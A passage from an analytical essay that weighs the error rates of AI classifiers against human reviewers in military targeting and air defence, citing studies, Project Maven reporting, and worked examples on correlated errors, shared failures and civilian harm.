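Research outside the military has found a similar pattern. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people outperformed the AI, but to fall short of the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. In one experiment on recognising birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time,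 the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

One explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. If so, trained analysts might gain from a mediocre classifier, while a crew that cannot judge a track for itself would do better not to override a good one. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and few resemble air defence. Comparing a person-AI team with the better of the person or the AI alone is also a demanding test, because a commander may not know in advance which is better. For a navy that requires a person to decide, the comparison with people alone is more useful, and in that comparison people did better with AI.

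The reviewer's role affects the kind of error as well as the number. Suppose 100 hostile and 10,000 harmless aircraft approach, and the machine flags 90 of the hostile ones and 500 of the harmless ones. A reviewer who sees only the flagged aircraft cannot correct the machine's ten misses. If the reviewer clears 400 of the flagged harmless aircraft and nine of the flagged hostile ones, total errors fall from 510 to 119, but misses rise from 10 to 19.

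Checking also works only if the reviewer's errors differ from the machine's. If each is wrong in 10% of cases, the chance that both are wrong about the same case is

0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9

where r is the correlation between their errors. It is 1% if the errors are independent, 5.5% if r is 0.5, and 10% if the reviewer always repeats the machine's mistakes. Showing him the machine's answer first probably raises r. One officer who used Maven described agreeing with it in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept.", according to Kraus. That rhythm would make sense if the detections were nearly always right, but it leaves little time to find out whether they are.

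### Is the human error rate the right standard?

Supporters of military AI argue that a machine needs only to make fewer errors than the people it would assist or replace. An army that rejects an imperfect machine still relies on crews who also mistake friends for enemies, as the Stinger teams did in the desert. A member of the Maven team who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011 told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot". Another member blamed delays to Maven for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in a drone strike that the US military carried out in Kabul without Maven's help.

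The argument is sound, but these examples support it weakly. Nobody has run a classifier on the evidence from either attack, and in Kabul a detection would have saved lives only if somebody had seen it in time and believed it. The 60% and 84% that Bloomberg reported suggest that a machine can do worse than a person, although the team member who witnessed the 2011 attack claimed that "the machine can't be worse than a human". A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven complained that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks this is easy to answer, because software can spot civilians whom people miss. It did so with the farmer, but one rescue does not establish an error rate.

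Applying the standard also requires a human error rate, which varies with the conditions and the task. Kogler's soldiers, without an aid, shot about twice as many friendly targets when wearing the darkest goggles as when wearing the clearest. The staff in the third DASH trial would probably have produced far more valid plans for a familiar problem. A fair test would give people and machine the same cases, information and time, with the same ratio of harmless to hostile objects that they would meet in use. Even then, the acceptable error rate depends on the place. Manson describes military planners who would tolerate more mistakes in a stretch of ocean that civilian ships had left than in a city.

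Two systems with the same average error rate can also carry very different risks. Suppose 100 ships' crews each have a 1% chance of misidentifying an aircraft on a given day, independently of one another. The chance of ten or more errors on one day is less than one in a million. If all 100 ships instead run a classifier that fails completely in conditions that occur on 1% of days, the average number of errors is the same, but all 100 ships make the error on the same day. Human errors are not fully independent either, as when the gunners off Sicily followed one man's fire. However, developers can correct a shared classifier on every ship with a single update.

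The errors may also fall on different people. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 2% of objects in familiar surroundings and 20% in unfamiliar ones, and five-sixths of the objects it classifies are in familiar surroundings. Its overall error rate is 5%, the same as a crew that is wrong 5% of the time everywhere. But people in the unfamiliar surroundings face four times as much risk from the classifier as from the crew. Two systems with the same overall error rate can also differ in how many of their errors lead to an airliner being shot down and how many let a missile through.

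A lower error rate does not guarantee fewer victims, since faster targeting allows more attacks. If software halves the share of strikes that hit civilians but commanders order five times as many strikes, two and a half times as many will hit civilians. Manson reports that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 campaign against Iran, and that Maven helped speed up the process. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm in Somalia, where civilian deaths rose after it arrived in December 2017. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* notes that changes in US policy also contributed to that rise. The rise therefore does not show that the software caused the deaths. Separating the two influences would require comparing strikes made with and without Maven, but the US military keeps the number of Maven-aided strikes secret.
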